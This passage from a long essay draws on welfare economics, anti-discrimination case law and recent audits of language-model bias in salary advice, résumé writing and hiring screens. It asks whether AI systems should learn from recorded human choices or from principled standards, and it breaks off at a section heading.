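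His later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, explains how unreasoned preferences can go wrong. People learn to repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, mostly without noticing, and they extend these lessons to situations that are only superficially similar. Someone with good reason to resent a bad teacher may dislike a stranger years later because he has the teacher's accent. A manager could come to distrust a whole group of applicants in the same way.

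*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) discusses Robert Sugden's objection to this approach. Sugden doubts that removing a person's errors would reveal a rational agent with settled preferences. If he is right, an outsider who tries to correct a choice may be inventing a preference. *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* (Heath, 1988) criticizes Harsanyi for basing his theory on people's decisions and then excluding the rash or excited ones. Heath considers this exclusion both inconsistent and a threat to liberty.

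Agan and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain of a person's true preferences. But sometimes there is no need to guess, because the person can be asked to reconsider. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose using algorithms as thought partners that help people work out what they want. For example, a system could show a recruiter that she had rejected two applicants whose records matched those of people she had shortlisted, and ask whether she wanted to keep her decision. She might correct herself, or she might keep the decision and so reveal something about herself, possibly something unpleasant.

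### Taking the job that is open

A worker can think hard about a job and still take it without liking it. In the crowding example, the five women shut out of the first market took jobs in the second at £11.50 an hour, and some would leave at once if the first market opened to them.

Others might stay, because people can stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called this adaptive preference formation. In the fable behind the title, a fox finds it can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasted this unnoticed adjustment with a deliberate decision to make the best of things. He doubted that satisfying people's wants could be the measure of a just society when limited options had shaped those wants.

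Gabriel drew on Amartya Sen to raise a similar worry about people who learn to be content with little. Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows there were generally more deprived than widowers, yet only 2.5% of them described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers.

Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to work in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. Women there did heavier work than men for lower pay and had no prospect of promotion. Jayamma did not protest, because she saw no chance of change. A pay system trained on the kiln's records would learn from a woman who turned up every day for years, accepted the wage on offer and never asked for more. Nussbaum concluded that preferences alone can't determine what people are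 owed. She drew up a list of central capabilities that everyone should have whether or not they ask for them, including the right to seek work on an equal basis with others.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objects to treating women like Jayamma as though they had lost the ability to choose. Jayamma may have known that the pay was unfair and decided that she would lose her job if she protested. Her silence would then be a sensible response to her circumstances rather than a distorted preference. Uma Narayan has similarly described women who comply with restrictive customs as making a bargain, giving up one thing to gain another. An official who overrides such a bargain may both leave the woman worse off and insult her.

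Khader keeps the concept but reserves it for preferences that are bad for a person's basic well-being, that formed in bad conditions and that the person would probably give up in better ones. Suspecting such a preference is a reason to talk to the person rather than to decide for her. Many writers have looked for distorted preferences only among the worse off. But men who have always earned more than women may have grown used to that too, so their sense of a normal wage deserves the same scrutiny.

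Goodin, in *Shaping public policies*, is much more willing to let outsiders judge. He calls choices "simply misleading indicators of preference" and argues that when adaptation has distorted people's view of their own interests, public officials can often assess those interests better, because officials have no personal stake and no need to console themselves. Even if this is true of officials, the argument fails for an employer, who does have a stake. If women accept £11 an hour for work that would otherwise cost £12, the employer saves £1 an hour by believing that they are content.

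Letting someone act on a choice is different from using the choice as evidence, and keeping the two separate removes much of the worry about disrespect. A system can offer a woman the shop job she applied for without recording £11 as a fair price for her work or steering the next woman toward the shop. English judges have drawn a similar line. Lord Denning refused to let an employer rely on a woman's acceptance of lower pay, but he did not tell her to turn down the job. A designer who wants to know which work women prefer could ask them to choose between the two jobs at equal pay, with both really open to them. Adaptation may still affect their answers for a while, so the answers would be better evidence than the old choices but not conclusive.

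### Wanting others to do worse

Harsanyi's true preferences can still be malicious, because a person can be well informed, think calmly and still want to hurt others. He therefore excluded "clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, our duty to satisfy other people's preferences comes from general goodwill toward them, and goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. He thought a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing".

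Harsanyi noted that another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, disagreed. Smart held that pleasure in someone else's pain is bad only because of its consequences. Excluding antisocial preferences also seems to conflict with Harsanyi's principle that a person's own preferences are the final criterion of what is good for him. His best defense is that he can accept that revenge would satisfy the vengeful while denying that anyone else has a duty to provide it. It is harder to say which preferences are antisocial, since a father who thinks, without ill will, that women belong at home may do his daughters more harm than an envious neighbor would.

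Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about how other people should fare. Suppose Ann and Bob want the same job equally, and 20 strangers think such jobs should go to men. If everyone's preferences count, Bob wins by 21 to 1, and Ann loses because of what other people think of her. Dworkin regarded this as a form of double counting, since Bob benefits both from his own preference for the job and from the strangers' preferences about who should get it. H. L. A. Hart replied that each person is still counted only once, and that ignoring the 20 strangers would leave their preferences uncounted.

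Hart's reply seems right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Ann's prospects should not depend on strangers' opinion of women. A more serious difficulty is that Dworkin's rule also excludes kindness, such as a mother's wish for her son to find work. Ng (1999) suggests counting the happiness people feel when others do well, but not concern for others that goes beyond that feeling. If it also covered hostility, this rule would seem to count a bigot's real distress at seeing Ann hired, which Dworkin wanted to exclude.

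Some personal preferences also depend on external ones. Dworkin's example was a white law student who prefers white classmates because he holds Black people in contempt. His preference is about the company he keeps, but he has it only because of what he thinks of others. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats such preferences as a separate category. Dworkin thought personal and external preferences were often impossible to disentangle in practice, and that this was a reason to give people rights that no majority preference can override.

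In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin considers rights an incomplete solution because they filter only the output of a decision. He argues that a society that counts degrading preferences and then blocks the worst results has already disrespected its members, so he would rather filter the preferences themselves. Output filters can also miss harms in a learning system. If a retailer's system learns from customers who dislike dealing with women, a rule requiring equal pay will stop the retailer from paying women less for the same job, but the system can still recommend hiring fewer of them.

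To justify the filtering, Goodin looks for reasons within people's own preferences:

- A choice may misrepresent what the person wants, for instance because he lacked information.
- People may agree to give up meddling in one another's lives if everyone else does.
- A person may wish he didn't have a preference, as an unwilling smoker does.
- A preference may conflict with something that the person's other preferences imply.
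- The reason for counting everyone's preferences, which is respect or sympathy for people, may itself rule some of them out.

The fourth ground is the easiest to abuse. Goodin argues that a sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes the man's dignity, so the sadist implicitly needs public policy to respect it. The argument is ingenious, but a designer who reasons this way could probably attribute any preference he likes to anyone. Goodin accepts that filtering may eventually have to rely on ideals that don't come from people's preferences.

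People also do some of this filtering themselves. Goodin describes Thai villagers whose votes on public works differed substantially from what they had told researchers beforehand, because the village meetings drew attention to community values. He argues that people express private wants in markets and more public-spirited ones when they vote. A system that learns from what people buy and whom they hire will therefore learn different preferences from the same people than one that learns from how they vote.

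### A customer who prefers men

A man in a clothing store asks for a male assistant. His request could have several motives, and the three theories treat those motives differently.

| Why he asks | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks women shouldn't have such jobs | Ignore it if ill will lies behind it | Ignore it as external | Ignore it on several grounds |
| He wrongly believes men know more about suits | Replace it with a wish for good advice | Count it, unless contempt lies behind the belief | Replace it with a wish for good advice |
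| He is embarrassed to have a woman measure him | Count it | Count it | Count it |

A record of sales would look the same in all three cases. Suppose each shop assistant serves 100 customers a day and sells to 20% of those willing to buy from them, but ten customers refuse to buy from a woman. A man then makes 20 sales and an equally good woman makes 18. A system trained to predict sales would rate the man higher, even though the figures are accurate. This is Becker's case of customer prejudice again, so neither measuring sales more carefully nor removing prejudiced managers would help. A designer could compare assistants on telephone or online orders where customers can't tell who is serving them, but most shops have no such record for the same work.

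American courts have mostly refused to investigate customers' motives. Title VII allows an employer to hire by sex only where sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the normal operation of the business reasonably requires it. Celio Diaz, the plaintiff in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), had applied to be a flight attendant with Pan Am, which hired only women for the job. The trial judge accepted evidence that passengers preferred women and that women were better at reassuring nervous fliers.

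The Fifth Circuit reversed the decision. It held that an employer could exclude one sex only if hiring both would undermine the essence of the business, which for an airline is carrying passengers safely. Pan Am could look for applicants who were good at calming people, but it could not assume that no man had that skill. The court added that it would make no sense to let customers' prejudices justify the exclusion, because those prejudices were largely what Congress had passed the law to overcome. An employer may rely on customer preference only if it could not otherwise provide its main service.

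The ruling is stricter than any of the three theories. A nervous passenger who finds women soothing bears men no ill will and wants something only for himself, so Harsanyi and Dworkin would probably count his preference. The Fifth Circuit gave it almost no weight because satisfying it would have closed an occupation to men. Pan Am also had less to lose by ignoring the preference than a single firm usually does, because the law bound its American competitors too and passengers could not easily find another airline that would satisfy it.

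Other courts have taken the same approach. In *Wilson v. Southwest Airlines* (1981), a federal court in Texas rejected the airline's argument that its "love" advertising required female attendants and ticket agents. In *Fernandez v. Wynn Oil* (1981), a company argued that its South American clients would not deal with a woman as director of international operations. The Ninth Circuit held that such a preference could not justify excluding women. Fernandez still lost, because the trial court had found her unqualified for the job.

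The main exception is privacy. Courts have let some employers consider sex when hiring staff to wash or undress patients. This exception would also cover some versions of the embarrassed customer example, though probably not a customer buying a suit. It does not extend to race. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), the Seventh Circuit ruled against a nursing home that had kept a Black nursing assistant away from a resident who did not want Black staff. The home had written the resident's preference on the assistant's daily assignment sheet, so the preference would have been in the training data of a scheduling system trained on past assignments.

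## What do current language models do with records of pay and hiring?

Language models learn from a much larger record than any one employer's files. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes job ads, salary figures and many people's opinions about who should do which work. This teaches the model to reproduce patterns in the text, including prejudiced ones. Developers then train it further, partly on human comparisons of its answers, to make it more helpful and less offensive. This later training may suppress the prejudiced patterns, miss them or overcorrect for them.

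Researchers test which of these happens by repeating the correspondence experiment with a language model in the employer's place. They send the same request many times, changing only a name or a stated sex, and compare the answers. Developers replace models quickly, so most of these audits describe models that few people would choose today.

### Advice on what salary to ask for

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models what salary a job applicant in Denver should request. The applicant mentioned their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and was seeking a junior or senior post in one of five fields, such as law or medicine. The model had to reply with only a dollar figure. They asked each question 30 times and compared the figures for pairs of applicants, such as a man and a woman or a refugee and an expatriate. The figures differed significantly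 in 111 of 400 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. In many cases the models advised women to ask for substantially less than men.

When the researchers combined the traits that had attracted the highest and lowest figures, the models recommended significantly higher pay for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, telling the same models to answer as a woman, a migrant or a Black person made a significant difference in only 5 of 720 comparisons, so a developer who checked only test scores would have missed the bias in their pay advice.

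Those models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now out of date, but the pattern has appeared again since. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports 6,000 queries that stated a person's gender. The recommended salary was higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age, by an average of $2,408 overall. In a second study, only the name indicated gender, and each model answered 20,000 queries. Every model recommended more for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 to $15,915, so the direction of the gap is much better established than its size.

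She asked what salary to request, and past pay doesn't determine what she should request, even if the lower figure is a realistic forecast of what employers will pay a woman. If she asks for the lower salary and gets it, employers' records will contain one more underpaid woman. Sorokovikova and colleagues add that assistants increasingly remember earlier conversations, so a user may get different advice even if she doesn't mention her sex in the question.

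Models don't reproduce the pay gap in every task. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four models invented workers in 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, they gave men and women the same salary, whereas official US figures show men earning about $7,000 more. Other models do show a pay bias when they give advice, so testing a model only on invented workers isn't enough to rule out that bias.

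### Invented women, invented careers

For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan used GPT-4o mini in June 2024 to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, giving it only the occupation and the applicant's name. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

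GPT-4o mini probably picked up a distortion in how people depict women. Women also look younger than men in the nearly 1.4 million online images and videos that the researchers examined, and nine language models trained on online text associate women with youth. The model was not copying the workforce, since US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women.

The researchers then had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. This difference was small, amounting to 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

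The missing experience may matter more than the scores. A woman who asks a model to draft her résumé can correct the draft, but if she doesn't, an employer will see a weaker candidate. Hiding her name from the employer would not help, just as it would not have helped with the biased recommendation letters in Bohren and colleagues' experiment.

### Screening that favors women and Black applicants

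*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims over its screening software, which many of the largest US companies use. The claims allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The paper's own audit found that most recent language models tend to favor Black applicants and women.

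They gave 14 models pairs of fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model answered yes or no to each applicant separately. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.1% of the total. The researchers tested 13 of the models for gender bias in the same way. The table shows some of the results.

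| Model | Released | Race favored | Gender favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | White, by 2.1 points | Men, by 1.9 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No clear gap | Women, by 5.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Black, by 3.0 points | Women, by 0.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Black, by 0.6 points | Women, by 1.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Black, by 1.0 points | Women, by 2.1 points |
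| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black, by 1.6 points | Women, by 0.7 points |

No model released after 2023 significantly favored white or male applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and are now approaching neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that account, but GLM-5.1, the newest in the audit, still has one of the larger race gaps. The claim that models used to favor white applicants also rests on GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. It approved 91% of applicants, so its two-point gap mattered less than the similar gap among large US employers, who contacted only about a quarter of theirs. Many of the 14 models are small and cheap, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Larger models that reason first may behave differently.

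In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions. Each model saw every pair of résumés twice, with the names swapped the second time, so an unbiased model would pick women half the time. The models picked women in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, and all 22 significantly favored them. When the models rated résumés one at a time, though, women's advantage was negligible. A slight preference that hardly affects a score can decide the outcome when two applicants are otherwise equal.

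The order of the résumés mattered more than gender, since the models chose whichever came first 63.5% of the time. Language models wrote all the résumés and job descriptions, so real applications might produce different results.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions against bias work. In a simple setting, with real résumés and a warning not to discriminate, race gaps nearly disappeared. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With Meta's details added and the warnings still in place, Mistral Small's preference for Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

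Having the models reason before answering removed the gap in that setting, but it came back when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gap stayed about the same after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause.

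### One model, two directions

Other audits find a preference for men. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) gave six small open models 332,044 job ads from an Indian government website and asked whether an equally qualified "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" should get an interview. Most of the models favored men, especially for better-paid jobs. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time, but Gemma chose her 87.3% of the time.

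The researchers then adjusted each model so that it chose women for exactly half of the jobs. Most models still picked women for the jobs with lower advertised pay. The jobs for which Llama 3.1 picked women paid about 9% less than those for which it picked men, and for Ministral the difference was about 57%. Llama 3, an older model, picked women for jobs that paid about 16% more. Women and men can therefore get equal numbers of interviews and still be separated into different jobs in the way Bergmann described. Llama 3.1 also tended to choose women for jobs with flexible hours and men for night shifts, a division similar to the one between Next's shops and warehouses.

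Gao and colleagues tested the same version of Llama 3.1 and found that it slightly favored women, but in this audit it chose them only 41% of the time. The tasks were different. Gao and colleagues had the model assess a single named applicant for an American job, while this audit had it choose between a man and a woman without résumés. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are also inconsistent. It ranked men's résumés higher in *FAIRE* (2025), but Rozado found that it favored women.

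*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a Japanese study, suggests that the direction of gender bias depends on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job descriptions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of job postings for six models and found that an explicit demographic label was the main cause of bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design can affect the results as much as the demographic bias it measures. An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit to show how a model will treat its applicants, and has to test the model with its own instructions and job descriptions.

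### What later training overrides

In correspondence experiments, American employers have tended to favor white applicants, so a model that simply imitated them should too. Some models favor Black applicants instead, which suggests that later training has overridden part of the record. The most direct evidence comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), a study of 29 models. They favored women and Black candidates but penalized disabled ones. The study traces this to alignment, the later training meant to make models behave well. Alignment changed the models' internal representation of disability in a way that lowered the odds of hiring, and changed their representations of gender and race in a way that raised them.

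Alignment seems to have taught the models separate lessons about particular groups, since a general rule of equal treatment should have shrunk all three gaps. This differs from the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described, which arises because employers never see the work of people they reject. Rozado, however, leaves open whether the preference for women comes from the original text, the later training or something else.

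In Rozado's audit, the models favored women more strongly in occupations that already employ more women, so they seem to have combined a general preference for women with the usual stereotypes about jobs. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found a similar mixture in models from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but most of them recommended paying her less. The pay gaps were usually small, at less than three cents on the dollar across all industries, and GPT-4 and Gemini did not show them.

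These two biases don't cancel out, because a retailer that followed such advice would hire more women and pay each of them less than an equally qualified man. Gabriel's argument that we can't derive what a machine ought to do from existing choices gives developers a reason to override the record, but what replaces it isn't necessarily fair. Probably no developer meant to help Black applicants by three points and penalize disabled ones.

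### Why fair words come with unfair numbers

Training a model on ratings of individual answers can teach it to reject a stereotype about pay without removing the stereotype's effect on the salaries it suggests. If someone asks whether women deserve lower pay, the stereotype is in the question, and a human rater can easily mark down a bad answer. But suppose one rater sees the model advise a woman to ask for $95,000, and another sees it advise an equally qualified man to ask for $100,000. Both figures are plausible, so neither rater has reason to object, and the bias is visible only when the two answers are compared.

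Even a model's stated ratings can hide a bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an audit of nine models that rated scientific papers. Some biases that hardly appeared in the ratings re-emerged in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating. Suppose a model gives one applicant a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. If it always reports the most likely rating, both applicants get a 7, but their expected ratings are 7.4 and 6.6. A slightly different question could lead the model to rate them differently.

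A model's explanation of a hiring decision may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for decisions that were biased on average and found no mention of race or gender. They looked more closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and found that it always gave some other reason.

They had more success editing the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for text about men and for text about women, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u, with a length of one. They then replaced each activation v with

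v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the gender direction, and b is the midpoint between the averages for men and women. If men average 3 and women average 1, b is 2. The edit moves an applicant at 3 down to 2 and an applicant at 1 up to 2, and leaves everything else in v unchanged. The researchers did the same for race.

Editing the four open models usually reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It worked even when the only clue to an applicant's race was a link to a historically Black college. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. But the edit only stops a model from using gender or race itself. If earlier employers never let a woman supervise anyone, her résumé will still show no supervisory experience.

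### Reward models and dialect

Human comparisons of answers can also introduce bias through the reward models that developers train on them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also called African American English. They took 1,843 requests in mainstream English, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and translated them into the dialect with a set of rules.

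The reward models chose the preferred answer about four percentage points less often after translation, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the number when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it reversed that ranking when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The reward models also gave lower scores to answers in the dialect, even when the request was in the dialect too. A language model trained on those scores would learn to answer Black users in mainstream English. Some users may want that, although the scores were not based on asking them. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less desirable when it used the dialect.

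The evidence is weaker for text written by people. In 2,365 pairs of such texts, nine reward models scored the dialect higher and six scored it lower. Reward models may have given the translations lower scores partly because the writing was awkward. In earlier work, reviewers rated the naturalness of text from one of the translation programs at only about 3 out of 5. The human-written texts also had a drawback, since most came from social media and none was an answer to a request.

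The cause of the bias is also unclear. Raters may dislike the dialect, or they may see so little of it that the reward model never learns to judge it. Mire and colleagues found that the dialect is scarce in the data used to train reward models, which supports the second explanation, but they did not study the raters. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi mention work by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models recommended speakers of the dialect for less prestigious jobs. A model could therefore favor an applicant with a distinctively Black name and still mark down a cover letter written in the dialect. All of this research predates the newest models, and better data may have since reduced the problem.

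### When people and models learn from each other

People who take a model's advice may later supply the data for its successor. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, asked whether this loop could fix false opinions in place. In their theory, one model and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user gathers evidence and tells the model what they believe, and the model combines these beliefs and reports back. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said. If λ₁ is the weight the model gives each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight users give the model's, the group settles on a false answer when

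(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the left side is 1.21, so each trip from users to the model and back increases existing confidence by 21%. New evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so early errors eventually outweigh it. If both weights are 0.09, the left side is 0.81, so old opinions fade with each trip and the group finds the truth. With thousands of users, very little trust would be enough for lock-in, though Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

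They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people with opinions on subjects such as population decline. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model summarized everyone's views, and the simulated people then updated their own. On all four subjects, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. But the simulated people never received new evidence, the researchers had told them how far to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

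Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations between real users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that are now obsolete. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions arrived, but only two results were statistically significant.

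Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and it may be weaker than that. Something else could have changed on the same dates, and people can write about fewer subjects without agreeing more about them. The researchers recommend randomized trials, which would be easiest for the companies that run chatbots.

They did not study pay, where the loop could be harder to break. Their theory assumes that the truth stays fixed while people argue about it, so new evidence can in principle correct a mistake, but a salary has no such fixed value. If enough women ask for the lower figure that an assistant suggests, and employers agree to it, that figure becomes the market rate for women. Accurate data will then confirm it, as in Coate and Loury's model.

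## Should a machine aim at human behavior at all?

Developers who train a language model not to repeat the prejudices in its training text are overriding part of the record of human behavior, so they need some other idea of what the model should aim for. Researchers seldom provide such an idea. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about making AI systems act in line with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and only 9% based them on principles. In 91%, the researchers did not specify whose values the system should follow.

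The sample may overrepresent papers that rely on preferences, because Smart and colleagues collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers, three of which were explicitly about learning from human preferences or feedback. Their annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values. Still, a developer who never asks what values are will probably aim for whatever behavior is in the data, such as existing wages in the case of a pay system.

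### Copying pedestrians

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two kinds of value alignment. Mimetic alignment imitates what people do, choose or say they value. Anchored alignment ties a machine's behavior to things worth having for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in well-known cases, such as when a gunman is looking for your spouse.

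Kim and colleagues' main argument against pure imitation is that no conclusion about what ought to happen follows from facts alone. Lying wouldn't be right just because few people told the truth, and the fact that retailers pay shop staff £1 less than warehouse staff doesn't mean they should. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would make the inference from behavior valid, but Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people don't want to share all the values they observe in one another. Most people cheat a little, for example. Majorities can also be wrong, as when a Pennsylvania convention voted by 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

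Imitation sometimes works. Collin Johnson and Benjamin Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians who did so. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out that on a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". They conclude that anyone who chooses well-behaved pedestrians as training data is already applying ethical principles.

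Copying pedestrians also worked for the wheelchair because keeping right is a convention. Neither side is better in itself, so the main reason to choose one is that other people do. With wages, a retailer has a commercial reason to pay shop staff £1 less if every other retailer does, but that doesn't make the gap fair. A designer could train a pay system only on retailers that pay both groups equally, much as the wheelchair learned only from polite pedestrians. But a designer who picked those retailers for their fairness would already have decided that the gap was unfair.

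Leaving information out is also an ethical choice. The Moral Machine, a website run by MIT's Media Lab, collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, but its scenarios did not mention race. Kim and colleagues argue that a system based on these answers would not accurately represent any culture's values, because it would omit racial bias. It would also lack an ethical basis, because nobody would have evaluated the other preferences in it, such as saving the young before the old. A pay system has the same two problems if its designer deletes workers' sex from the data and accepts everything else.

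### Principles first, observation second

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose a hybrid approach in which principles set the standard and observation supplies the facts.

1. The designer writes each of the machine's rules as an action plan, which says that certain reasons justify a certain action.
2. An ethical principle turns the plan into a test proposition, a claim that has to be true if the plan is ethical.
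3. Observation of people helps establish whether the claim is true.

Suppose the software in an ambulance uses the siren whenever this would shorten the trip. The generalization principle requires that the reason for an action could still hold if everyone with that reason acted the same way. If all ambulances used sirens on every trip, drivers might start ignoring them, and sirens would no longer save time. The test proposition is

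◇ₐ P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

C(a) means that the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) means that a takes the action. The part beginning with ∀x means that everyone treats those reasons as justifying that action. P means that all of this is physically possible together, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe so. A survey of drivers could provide evidence about whether the proposition is true for sirens, but their answers would not determine what makes a rule ethical.

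Two other principles require a machine to choose the ethical option with the greatest total welfare and not to interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent. Popular opinion can matter in applying these principles too. In some places, drivers push into traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. Elsewhere the same move could cause a crash. A self-driving car needs to account for the local custom because it affects what will happen, even though local drivers aren't authorities on ethics.

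Suppose an employer bases offers on recruits' last salaries because it thinks these reflect earlier employers' independent judgments of their ability. If every employer did this, a salary would only reflect the judgment of a worker's first employer, so the reason would no longer hold. The rule therefore fails the hybrid's test, even if nobody can show that discrimination lowered any particular salary.

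However, the retailer's £11 wage passes. If the retailer pays £11 because that is enough to fill its shop jobs, its reason still holds when every other retailer pays £11. An employer that copied past salaries only to save money might pass too, so the result depends heavily on which reason the designer writes into the rule.

The £11 wage might still be wrong under the welfare principle, if a raise would help shop staff more than it would hurt owners, customers and anyone who lost a job. To estimate these effects, Kim and colleagues would treat people's preferences as rough evidence of their welfare, which brings back the problem of workers who have learned to expect little. They also don't claim that their principles are complete. Their scheme requires a machine to make its ethical decisions by explicit rules, which language models generally don't do, but they suggest that designers could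 extract approximate rules from a trained system and test those.

### Who sets the standard?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let the people affected by a system negotiate its standards. They accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. But they argue that preferences derive from people's values and reasons, and that utility theory can't show which preferences are acceptable. For broader systems, they would replace preference matching with standards suited to the system's social role. A general assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Different systems would follow different standards, instead of one system satisfying the combined preferences of humanity.

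A system that advises the retailer on pay has a role like a job assessor's. Suitable standards might require it to give a reason for every pay gap, ignore workers' sex and check whether a labor shortage has ended. Shop staff would help to set these standards, whereas they influence wage records only through the jobs they accept.

But real negotiations also depend on who has power. Corning's 1944 union agreement, for example, left the pay gap between male and female inspectors in place. One could count only the terms that people would accept under fair conditions, but then someone has to define fair conditions.

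Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that if the negotiators hold bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. They propose a minimum standard that no negotiation can lower. Under their proposal, a system's objective is competence, measured by results rather than by users' approval. It must be factually accurate, honest and lawful in pursuing that objective, and refuse a request if it can't meet all three requirements. For example, it could not exaggerate a treatment's benefits, even if this made patients more likely to take their medicine.

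Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want systems to adapt to local conventions and to reasonable disagreements, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation. Below it, they do not want systems to adapt even to very common practices. In a survey covering Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting a job through personal connections was common. Kazeev and Phan consider using connections a rational response to bad institutions, but a system that helped users adapt to the practice would help preserve it.

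Critics might say that this floor reflects Western ideas. Kazeev and Phan admit that it belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than popular opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably rules apply.

### The floor and the £1 gap

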